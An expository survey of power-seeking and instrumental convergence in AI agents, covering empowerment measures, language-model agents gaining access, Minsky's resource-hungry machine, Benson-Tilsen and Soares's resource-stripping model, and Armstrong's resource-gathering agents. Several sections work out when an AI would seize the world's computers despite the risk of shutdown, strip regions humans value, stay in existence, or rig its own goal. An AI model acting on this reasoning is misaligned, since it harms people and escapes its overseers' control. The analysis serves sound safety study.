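Their alternative was a tree search that spends more of its samples on opening moves that have already led to new states, plus a small bonus for moves it has rarely tried. One version gives extra credit to a move that reaches states the other moves do not, such as the move through a doorway. The search wastes fewer samples, but it needs a deterministic world and a complete model of it, and it may still neglect a route that reaches no new states until its end. An earlier shortcut, which the survey calls impoverished empowerment, keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most and extends those, so it loses any route that starts unpromisingly.

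An agent can also plan in larger steps. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, compute a policy for each of many local goals, such as fetching a key, and record each policy's chance of success and how long it takes. The agent can then chain these policies to plan much further ahead, and use empowerment to decide which goals are worth having. But somebody must specify the local goals and supply a model of the world that divides neatly into parts. The agent also doesn't count an outcome as an option if none of its stored policies leads to it.

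Unlimited computing power would not remove the difficulty. With eight steps, the agent can get from any cell in the small grid to any other, so every cell has the same empowerment. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-powerful agents have no reason to prefer one situation to another. The horizon has to be short enough for the agent's limits to matter, and how short is an open question. A chess program gets closer to its real goal by searching further, but maximising empowerment has no underlying goal that a longer search could approach.

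An agent needs little computation to read its bank balance. Klyubin and colleagues gave money as an example of a quantity that roughly tracks how many options its owner has, along with a chimpanzee's status and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. They suggested that evolution might turn such quantities into drives of their own. These proxies are easy to use because natural selection, or an economy in which people accept money for almost anything, has already done most of the work of linking them to options. The step in the argument that takes little computation is therefore to pursue a crude proxy of this kind, and it works only as well as the proxy tracks the agent's options. Chess pieces changed in worth when the rules changed, and a bank balance is of little use to an agent that nobody will trade with.

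### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used the idea to evaluate agents in which a language model chooses the actions, such as clicking a link or calling a software tool. They dropped the maximum from the definition. Their measure, effective empowerment, is how much information an agent's actual actions carry about its state a random number of steps later. An agent that always did the same thing in a given state would score zero, however well it chose. The agents' actions vary largely because they are given many different tasks. The agents know their goals, but the measure is calculated without using them.

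Counting states is hard when the agent receives them as text, because the same state can be described in many ways. Song and colleagues' program, EELMA, turns each observation and action into a list of numbers and learns to distinguish the observation that came later from others taken at random. It does this with and without the action as input, and the difference between the two scores indicates how much the action mattered. The researchers could calculate the correct empowerment values in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. Removing an instruction to reason step by step before acting reduced the agents' empowerment in the grid world from 0.19 bits to 0.01 and also lowered their performance.

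The researchers then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. On three of the four sites, empowerment and task reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site, the two measures were unrelated. The agents could navigate that site well enough, but they may have struggled to reason about prices. On a copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly but had about as much empowerment as two better models, because it left the test for real websites in 40 per cent of its runs. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39.

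The study compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. In the airline tasks, larger models had more empowerment (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74) and earned more reward. In the retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93 per cent of the time, the smaller models had more empowerment. They invented many different invalid commands and received a different error message for each, so their actions controlled what happened next without helping to complete the tasks.

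Song and colleagues add their own example in which the number of options is a poor guide. In a salary negotiation, one strong job offer can be worth more than several weak ones.

The measure did better at detecting when an agent gained access to something. In a modified version of one site, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could start its tasks. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment is never negative, so the negative value is an approximation error. Nearly all of the reliable difference came from the password. The measure could help people monitor agents for unexpected gains in access. The result is not evidence that the agent wanted access for its own sake, since it couldn't do any of its tasks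 without logging in.

### Assistants that increase a person's options

An assistant that has not been told what a person wants is much like the executor with the sealed will. It can give the person more options and let them choose. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, using assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. If a language model can easily predict the next stretch of a program, writing it themselves gives programmers little influence over the result. The researchers therefore trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. For each training example, they took the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a probability above a threshold. In the version they tested on people, the threshold was one in 16.

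Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one that was limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen preferred the trained one. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.18 per cent for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having more options and how much from having less to read. In a simulation where another language model played the programmer, the training raised the rate of correct solutions by an average of 192 per cent over a baseline trained on the same code in the ordinary way. All the problems came from programming competitions, which differ a good deal from everyday software.

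Ellis and colleagues note that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment instead would create a general power-seeking agent. Increasing the user's empowerment can also do harm, because some of the options one person gains in a shared space are taken from other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to five-by-five grids containing a user, an assistant and some boxes. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of ability, and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with that. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

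| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could not pull boxes pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it did not help the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it might get in the way. Assistants that maximised empowerment froze it much less often, and Yang and colleagues think this is because the empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

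Another assistant in the study maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where serving the user alone had reduced the bystander's options, this objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the others. But the user reached significantly fewer goals.

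## Three goals too hard to compute: a famous proof, a hash value and a very long deliberation

Chess programs can learn what a rook is worth from the results of millions of games. An agent that wants to prove one particular theorem has no such record, because it will succeed at most once. It may still suspect that a bigger computer would help, and a well-known story about an AI gathering resources depends on that suspicion.

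### Minsky's machine

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers and search through proofs more efficiently. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for the story, rather than anything by Minsky. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a larger version from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the AI turns the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

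Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which the function equals zero), which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Some zeros are easy to find, and Riemann conjectured that all the others lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. The machine could recognise a valid proof by checking each step, but it doesn't know how to find one.

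Hardware alone would not get it far. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2002 that the whole observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. Suppose a machine listed every possible text in order of length and could somehow check each in one operation. With 10¹²⁰ operations, it would cover all texts of up to about 400 bits, or 50 characters, and each doubling of its hardware would add one bit to that length. By comparison, the most compact formal proof of the hypothesis so far is about 76,000 lines long.

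So Minsky's machine would need a method that cuts the search down enormously, and how much extra computers would help depends on that method.

### How the proof was found

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and it also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. He published it only in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in the proof. The Lean community certified it the next day.

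Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis before. Anthropic reported that an earlier request to do so had produced only a related result, as a by-product. Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* covered that attempt on 12 August. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) points out that AI had also proved that no zero of the relevant kind lies more than 3/8 away from the line. Alpöge's timeline, summarised in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), runs from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November.

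The central idea came from an easier analogue of the hypothesis, which mathematicians proved long ago for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's proof relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because they cannot be differentiated. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, constructions that carry one kind of highly symmetric function to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand.

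The rest of the proof is more familiar. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the chains give an upper bound on certain sums over primes. A zero to the right of the line would force these sums above the bound, so there are none on that side. The zeta function's symmetry pairs each zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

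Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided Claude's work extensively over months, and doubts that current AI could have managed alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a *Quanta* report that contrasts this work with OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in October, most of which took one prompt each. Alpöge says, though, that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

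Nobody outside the company knows how much computing power the search took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge did not disclose it, and argues that it was central to the result. The published figures are for checking the proof. Jay's *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026) gives 21 hours for compiling the original on a powerful rented machine. One independently written checker then went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes when Sutherland ran it (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

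These figures are relevant to another of Bostrom's worries in *Superintelligence*, that an AI might keep gathering resources after reaching its goal in order to be more certain that it had reached it. For this goal, an AI could become a good deal more certain by running a rented computer for about a day.

### What a better idea is worth

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, rewrote the argument and published a proof of about 76,000 lines, more than 99 per cent shorter than the original. An ordinary machine with 12 processor cores can build the new version in one or two hours. Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original with automatic tools that delete unused code. Jay reports that those tools could remove at most about 8 per cent, and that the trimmed version never compiled.

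The original was easy to improve on. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted he had let it grow because he found big numbers funny. The improvement is still a fair small-scale example of how a better idea can replace a great deal of hardware. The chain of theta lifts is a far larger example, if the alternative is listing texts.

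Ideas can depend on hardware, however. Claude could suggest the chain because Anthropic had trained it on a very large number of computers. Those computers were there from the start, so the episode does not show whether a machine without them would have tried to get them.

Such a machine could not easily have known that the idea was close, either. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Williams adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05 per cent and called any figure above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. An agent that relied on these forecasts in October would have concluded that it probably had to wait most of a decade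 or longer, which is ample time to build computers.

Whether to seize them is a separate decision, and a short calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose the machine has a chance b of finding a proof if it leaves the world alone, and a higher chance a if it takes over the world's computers. The attempt succeeds with probability s. If it fails, people switch the machine off and it never finds a proof. A machine that cares about nothing except the proof should make the attempt when s × a is greater than b, which means when

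s > b/a.

If the machine already has a 90 per cent chance of success and seizing the computers would raise that to 99, it needs to be at least 91 per cent sure of getting away with the seizure. If it has a 1 per cent chance and the computers would raise that to 50, it needs to be only 2 per cent sure. Poor prospects therefore make a risky seizure more attractive, provided that more resources would improve them. This is a respectable argument that hard goals are more dangerous than easy ones. A good idea makes seizure less attractive, because it raises the chance of success without the computers. Since November 2026, the machine could download the proof.

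The calculation leaves out any harm to the Earth and its inhabitants, because the machine places no value on them. If the attempt carried no risk, the machine would make it for an improvement of a millionth of a percentage point.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled this indifference mathematically. Their universe has a finite number of regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state together determine its next state. The agent also divides a stock of resources among the regions. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there, and some actions return more resources than they use. Technology can also count as a resource if some actions require it.

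Each region gets a score at the end that depends only on its final state, and the agent's utility is the sum of these scores. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever state it ends in. For example, the agent would then have no reason to prefer a living meadow to a bare one, except for what it can get from the meadow.

The main result uses what they call a cheap lunch, a course of action in one region that never uses up the resources it needs and at some point produces new ones. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually recover the energy it took to make them. Suppose an agent's strategy extracts nothing from a region to which the agent is indifferent, and a cheap lunch is available there that needs only resources the strategy has left idle. The agent can then add the cheap lunch to its strategy without lowering its total score, because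 the other regions go on exactly as before and the state of this one doesn't affect the score.

This shows only that the agent loses nothing by stripping the region. It strictly prefers to strip the region if the new resources would let it do something better elsewhere. Any plan that leaves the region alone is then worse than one that takes the resources and uses them, so no best plan leaves it alone.

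Suppose an agent has two units of energy, two days, and a laboratory where each unit it spends adds 1 to its score. If it puts a unit into solar panels in a meadow on the first day, it gets that unit back plus two more by the second day.

| The agent's situation | Score if it leaves the meadow alone | Score if it builds panels |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the meadow, and the laboratory can use energy on the second day | 2 | 4 |
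| Indifferent to the meadow, but the laboratory can use energy only on the first day | 2 | 1 |
| Values an untouched meadow at 1, and the laboratory can use energy on the second day | 3 | 4 |
| Values an untouched meadow at 3, and the laboratory can use energy on the second day | 5 | 4 |

In the second row, the panels are still a cheap lunch, but the result does not apply because they take energy that the laboratory needs at the time. In the third row, the agent cares about the meadow and covers it anyway. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same lesson from their own example, in which an agent that places some value on the region where humans live does not necessarily protect it.

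They used the model to challenge several optimistic predictions. Some writers had argued that powerful AI would behave well because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. In the model, the agent trades only while trading brings it more than taking would. The physicist Frank Tipler had suggested that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In the model, plentiful resources elsewhere make no difference unless the agent has so much that more would be useless to it.

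The agent in the model faces no computational difficulty. It knows how every region responds to every action, and by definition it carries out the best of all feasible strategies. With ten actions in each of three regions and twenty steps, there can be 10⁶⁰ sequences of actions to compare, but the model doesn't count the computation needed to compare them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares openly say that they are describing what a sufficiently powerful agent would do if it could find a way to do it.

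Their agent therefore differs importantly from Minsky's machine, which they mention as an illustration. Suppose the agent wants a sheet of paper in one region to end up with a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis on it. Some sequence of pen strokes would produce the proof, and the agent picks the best sequence without searching, so it needs paper and ink but no supercomputers. A modeller could stipulate that the agent can write the proof only after building a computer, but the need for computing power would then be an added assumption. The theorem explains why an agent would want energy and matter for its work, but it doesn't cover Minsky's reason, which is that the agent cannot work out what to do.

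The theorem also assumes that extra resources never do harm. This holds for an agent that can ignore options without effort, but it can fail for a bounded agent. For example, an agent might have time to examine only ten strategies, picked at random from those available. If ten are available and one works, the agent finds it. If new resources raise the number to a thousand, of which two work, the agent finds a working one only about 2 per cent of the time. It could avoid this by remembering the original ten, but it would have to know that those were the ones to remember.

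### A hash equal to zero

Unlike Minsky's machine, which could recognise a proof once it had one, the agent in Yudkowsky's example could not recognise success. According to Arbital, its goal is for the SHA-512 hash of a digitised description of the universe's quantum state to be 0 as often as possible.

SHA-512 is a standard cryptographic function that takes a file of any size and returns a string of 512 bits, called its hash. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, in a pattern that nobody knows how to predict without doing the calculation. There are 2⁵¹² possible hashes, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴, and for practical purposes they are equally likely. Each state of the universe therefore has about 1 chance in 10¹⁵⁴ of hashing to zero, which is the agent's goal. Lloyd put the information content of the universe's matter and radiation at about 10⁹⁰ bits, which allows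 so many states that an enormous number of them must hash to zero, but the agent doesn't know which ones.

If an agent cannot predict which hash an action will lead to, every action has the same chance of producing a zero, whether the agent conquers a galaxy or sits still. Suppose the universe had received a new hash at every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the shortest interval physicists usually consider) since the Big Bang. The expected number of zeros so far would be about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁴, whatever anyone had done.

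Now suppose the agent can predict hashes after all. Before each step it works out the hash that would follow from each of k actions, and if one of them gives zero, it takes that action. This makes its chance of success at that step very nearly k times as large, so a thousand times as much computing power would make it a thousand times as likely to succeed. But even with all of Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations, and a hash that took only one operation to compute, the agent would have about 1 chance in 10³⁴ of finding a single zero.

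Counting operations does not quite rule out the search, because a quantum computer can search an unstructured list in about the square root of the usual number of steps. It would need about 10⁷⁷ evaluations instead of 10¹⁵⁴, and 10⁷⁷ is less than Lloyd's total. But all these searches require the agent to predict exactly what state of the universe would follow from its action.

An agent inside the universe cannot do that. Its memory is only part of the universe, so it has fewer possible states than the universe and cannot hold a different record for each. Knowing nearly the whole state would not help much either. If the agent is missing only ten bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible states with unrelated hashes. Even if it finds an action that gives zero for one of them, there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that this is the actual state. If it is missing 512 bits, the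 equivalent of 64 characters of text, even a perfect search leaves it hardly better off than if it acted at random.

As with Minsky's machine, whether the agent would gather resources depends on the ratio of b to a, not on how small they are. If a thousand times as many computers made success a thousand times as likely, the agent should risk everything for a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting them, even though success would remain almost impossible. If it cannot predict hashes at all, a equals b, so it has no reason to take any risk for resources or even to gather free ones.

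Doubt about these calculations would change the answer. The agent might suspect that SHA-512 has a flaw, that physics allows far more computation than Lloyd thought, or that some simpler description of the universe would count. Suppose it sees a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance that there is some way to succeed that only a much larger computer could discover. That is still 10¹⁰⁴ times its chance of succeeding with a single blind step. An agent that strictly maximised expected success would then devote all its resources to this remote possibility. It would need to trust probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate, and to believe that gathering computers was more likely to help than doing nothing. The second belief seems reasonable, since an agent that did nothing would not discover a way to succeed.

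The agent therefore seeks power because it sees some chance, however slight, of achieving the goal. The goal's difficulty alone would not give it a reason to do so.

Arbital also mentions an impossible goal, making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The chance of success is zero whatever the agent does and however much it owns, so an agent that understands this is indifferent between all its actions.

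An agent may not always understand its goal, though. For example, an agent might have wanted to find a zero of the zeta function that violated the Riemann hypothesis. Before the November 2026 proof, it would have had a good reason to collect computers, because researchers had already checked trillions of zeros and checking more looked like the way to find an exception. The proof shows that no exception exists, so the goal was contradictory all along and the hardware would have been wasted. The agent would have behaved just like Minsky's machine until it learned of the proof.

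### A deliberation too long to run

In *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a goal that is well defined, and perhaps even desirable, but takes far too long to compute. The definition begins with a mathematical description of a particular person's mind. It then places this person in an imaginary setting with practically unlimited time and computing power, where they can think about what would be good, build tools and seek whatever help they need. Eventually they write down a utility function, U, and the AI's goal is to maximise U. Nobody carries out the deliberation. It only defines U, much as "the trillionth prime number" defines a number even if you haven't worked it out.

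Christiano's proposal relies on the AI being able to reason about the outcome of the deliberation without running it. Mathematicians can sometimes do this with calculations too long to carry out. For example, 7 raised to the power 10²⁰⁰ has far more digits than could fit in the universe, but its last digit must be 1, because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and 10²⁰⁰ is a multiple of 4. The Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros, which nobody could check one by one, yet mathematicians have believed it for decades without a proof.

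A person's considered judgement can be partly predicted, unlike a hash, which is designed so that nobody can predict it without doing the calculation. Anyone can guess that the person would probably rank a flourishing world above a lifeless one, and can improve such guesses by studying what people value and how they change their minds. The AI could act on these guesses long before it could evaluate U, and could refine them as it learned.

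Even rather poor beliefs would be enough to give options a value. At the fork in the first section, the agent could go left to one end-state or right to a choice of three. Suppose it reaches the junction with an estimate for each of the three. With probability r an estimate is exactly right, and otherwise it is an unrelated number drawn from the same range. The agent cannot tell which estimates are right, so it takes the end-state with the highest one. On average this gives it

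r × 3/4 + (1 − r) × 1/2 = 1/2 + r/4.

An agent with probability r of being able to judge the end-states on arrival would value going right just as highly, but the agent here would never know the true value of anything it chose. For the hash goal, r is zero, so going right has no advantage.

An AI with Christiano's goal would therefore have reason, before it could evaluate U, to learn more about the likely result, acquire resources for later use, and stay in existence to use them. Energy and computers would help with a great many of the utility functions the person might write down, and computers would also help the AI work out which one the person would write.

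But the agent's beliefs about U also affect how it should go about this. Suppose it is considering putting solar panels on the meadow, and its situation is otherwise as in the first row of the table. It assigns a 30 per cent chance to U valuing the untouched meadow at 10, and a 70 per cent chance to U being indifferent. Leaving the meadow alone then has an expected value of 3, and building would gain only 2, so it doesn't build. In the model of regions, an agent strips whatever it does not care about, but an agent that is unsure what it cares about has to allow for the chance that it cares about many things.

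How much protection this gives depends on what the AI learns first. If it becomes good at building solar panels while it still knows little about people, it may put the chance that U values meadows at 5 per cent. It will then cover the meadow with panels, and its better beliefs will come too late to save it.

### Whether an agent can hold a goal it cannot compute

The discussion so far has treated these agents as having their goals even when they could do nothing about them. Jessica Taylor's essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) casts doubt on whether a limited agent's goals are independent of its abilities in this way. Taylor rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. In her view, a realistic agent does not divide neatly into values and beliefs, with intelligence improving the beliefs without changing the values. Her readers disagreed about whether a bounded agent can hold a goal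 it cannot compute.

One reason to deny that an agent can have a goal it can't compute is that a goal is supposed to explain what the agent does. If the agent can never work out which actions serve the goal, it must be choosing them some other way, such as by a count of resources or a rule of thumb. It would be simpler to say that the agent wants what the rule of thumb measures. On this view, an agent that claims to want a zero hash but spends its life gathering energy really wants energy.

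Chess programs are a reason to think that a program can have a goal it usually cannot compute, provided that the goal overrides the proxy whenever the program learns something relevant to the goal. Shannon's program usually relied on a proxy, pieces and mobility, but it would give up its queen as soon as its search found a forced win.

The same test separates the goals in this section. Minsky's machine passes because it would stop building computers for the search once somebody gave it a proof. An AI with Christiano's goal also passes, because evidence about what people would want on reflection would change what it did. If the definition of U had started from a different person, the AI would look for evidence about that person and might act differently.

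The hash goal fails the test if hashes really are unpredictable. An agent that wants the hash to be all zeros and one that wants it to be all ones could learn nothing that favours one action for the first and a different action for the second. If both gather resources in the hope of some discovery about SHA-512, they gather the same ones in the same way. They would act differently only if one of them made the discovery. Until then, the part of the agent labelled "wants zeros" does nothing, and any other label would fit it equally well.

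Arbital avoids the problem by restricting the orthogonality thesis to tractable goals. This is reasonable for a claim about how well agents can pursue their goals, but it leaves open how agents with intractable goals would behave in practice. An agent that gathers resources for a purpose it can never act on will never have enough to start spending them on that purpose. Observers, and perhaps the agent itself, will find it hard to tell such an agent from one that wants resources for their own sake.

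## Agents that do not yet know what they want

An executor with a sealed will can expect to open it eventually, so he has a reason to prepare. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, designed an artificial agent that likewise expects to learn its goal later. He wanted a model of an agent that only gathers resources, mainly as a baseline for judging how much other agents accumulate. He also wondered whether designers could somehow subtract this agent's motives from those of an ordinary agent, so that the ordinary agent would pursue its goal while gaining as little general power as possible.

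### A goal with an unknown sign

Armstrong's simplest version starts from an ordinary utility function u, such as the number of paperclips in the world. The agent's real utility is either u or −u, so it wants either as many or as few paperclips as possible. Which one depends on an event that has a probability of one half and that the agent cannot affect. Armstrong suggested using some cosmological fact learned from a distant galaxy.

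Suppose the news arrives tomorrow and the agent has three units of energy. With each unit it can make ten paperclips or melt ten of the many that already exist, today or tomorrow. Making ten today gains it 10 if its goal is u and loses it 10 if its goal is −u, so the expected gain is

½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0.

Melting ten today is also worth 0. But if it still has the unit tomorrow, it will know which to do and will gain 10 either way:

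½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10.

So it saves all three units, for an expected 30. It would swap a million paperclips for one more unit of energy, and it would be indifferent to getting a million paperclips along with the energy.

If the news arrives with probability p, each unit of energy is worth 10p. At p = 0 the agent has no use for energy, much as at the fork in the first section. Unlike at the fork, returns do not diminish here, because utility is proportional to the number of paperclips. The thousandth unit is worth as much as the first, as long as there is wire to bend or there are paperclips to melt.

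The same reasoning makes the agent careful with anything it cannot replace. Suppose it will turn out to value a meadow at either +10 or −10, with equal probability. If it waits to find out, it will keep the meadow in the first case and clear it in the second, which is worth 5 on average. Clearing the meadow today is worth 0. The agent would therefore cover it with solar panels today only if the panels were worth more than 5, even though the meadow's two possible values average to 0.

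This agent is supposed to want resources in general, but Armstrong noticed that what it wants still depends on u. He imagined a committee that decides how many paperclips the world should have. The agent would do almost anything to become the committee's president, but would hardly care about leading a similar committee for staples.

Armstrong therefore gave the agent a probability distribution over many utility functions, with each function u exactly as likely as its opposite −u. Every outcome then has an expected utility of zero, because the utilities from u and −u cancel out. The agent has no motivation for the present, but it gathers resources to use once it learns its goal. Power over paperclips becomes one of many useful things to have. Armstrong noted that some distributions would not help. If all the functions were tiny variations on u, the agent would want the presidency as before.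 He thought it natural to favour functions with short descriptions.

A commenter objected that no proper probability distribution can express complete ignorance. There are infinitely many utility functions, so if each had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite instead of 1. Statisticians call such a distribution an improper prior. An agent with a proper prior can calculate averages, but the best action will depend on the prior.

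For example, suppose the agent can buy only one of two machines, one that makes or melts ten paperclips and one that does the same for staples. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its goal is about paperclips and a 40 per cent chance that it is about staples, the paperclip machine is worth 6 and the staple machine 4. If each staple counts for two points instead of one, the staple machine is worth 8 and becomes the better choice. This is why Armstrong specified that the functions must have values that can be compared and added. An agent that knows its goal would make the same choices if every score were doubled.

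The objection seems right, but it weakens the idea of a pure resource gatherer more than it weakens the prediction that the agent will gather resources. Energy that could run either machine has some value under nearly any such prior, while the agent's preference between more specialised means depends on the prior.

### When the agent can affect what it will want

If the agent could influence the event that settles its goal, it might do better to influence that event than to collect energy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formally defines what it means for an agent to lack this influence. A process for learning a reward function is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not change it. A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the agent's choices make no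 difference on average to which reward function it ends up with.

In the paper's main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of whichever parent it asks. Banking would bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents agree and the child does not know what they think, it learns a fact about the world by asking either one. If the child knows that its mother will say banking and its father will say medicine, it chooses its own goal by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks its mother because banking brings the larger reward.

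Such an agent may act in ways that are bad for every goal it could have. Suppose the journey to the mother lowers the reward from either career by half a point. The child still goes, because a reward of 9.5 as a banker is more than a reward of 1 as a doctor.

An agent can sometimes make its future goal easier even when the process that sets the goal is unriggable. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide which side it plays and wants to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to receive the opposite goal. The probability that it will want White to win is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But it will now want to lose, whichever side it plays, and losing is much easier than winning. An agent that can shape its future goal in this way needs fewer resources, since it can pick a goal that requires few of them.

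*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) traced the problem to a conflict between following current values and learning new ones. The agent with the unknown sign has no such conflict, because tomorrow it will only learn what its utility function was all along. Its uncertainty favours saving energy until then. An expected change of goal can instead favour using energy now. An agent that wants paperclips today and expects programmers to make it want staples tomorrow has no reason to save energy for a successor with another goal, so it does better to turn that energy into paperclips tonight.

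### Kreps's theorem

Economists studied people who do not know what they will want long before anyone asked the question about machines. The idea goes back to *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (Koopmans, 1962). *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) turned it into a theorem about how a person ranks menus when she will later pick one item from the menu she chooses.

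Kreps assumed a finite number of items, a complete and consistent ranking of all the menus that can be made from them, and two further conditions.

1. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. This is preference for flexibility.
2. If adding certain items to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways.

The theorem states that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is some finite list of possible future tastes s, and some score U(x, s) for each item x under each taste, such that the person ranks every menu A by

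V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), with the maximum taken over the items x in A.

One finds the score of the menu's best item for each taste, then adds up the scores. The scores already include any probabilities.

Suppose a diner is choosing a restaurant for tomorrow. She is equally likely to be in the mood for fish or for steak. Fish is worth 6 to her in a fish mood and 0 in a steak mood, and steak is the reverse. An omelette is worth 4 in either mood. The table shows what each menu is worth on average, depending on how she learns her mood.

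| Menu | She will know her mood when she orders | She can find out, at a cost of 1.5 | She will never know before ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Steak | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Omelette | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fish and omelette | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Steak and omelette | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fish and steak | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| All three | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |

The first column of numbers follows Kreps's formula. For instance, the menu of fish and steak is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 6 = 6, more than either dish alone. Kreps wanted to allow for this. Someone who already knew her taste would value a menu only for its best dish, so combining two menus could never give her one better than both. The omelette is the best single dish, but it adds nothing to a menu that already has fish and steak. By the second condition, it would still add nothing if the restaurant introduced a soup.

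The theorem takes a ranking of menus and derives a list of tastes that would explain it, but the explanation need not be true. An agent that ranks menus by counting the items on each one meets both conditions. Its ranking fits a list with one taste for each item, where that item scores 1 and everything else scores 0. In a deterministic world, the empowerment-maximising agents of an earlier section therefore rank states as an agent would if it expected to want one reachable outcome, had no idea which, and placed no value on the others. An observer who saw only the ranking could not tell whether an agent was unsure of its goal or just liked having options.

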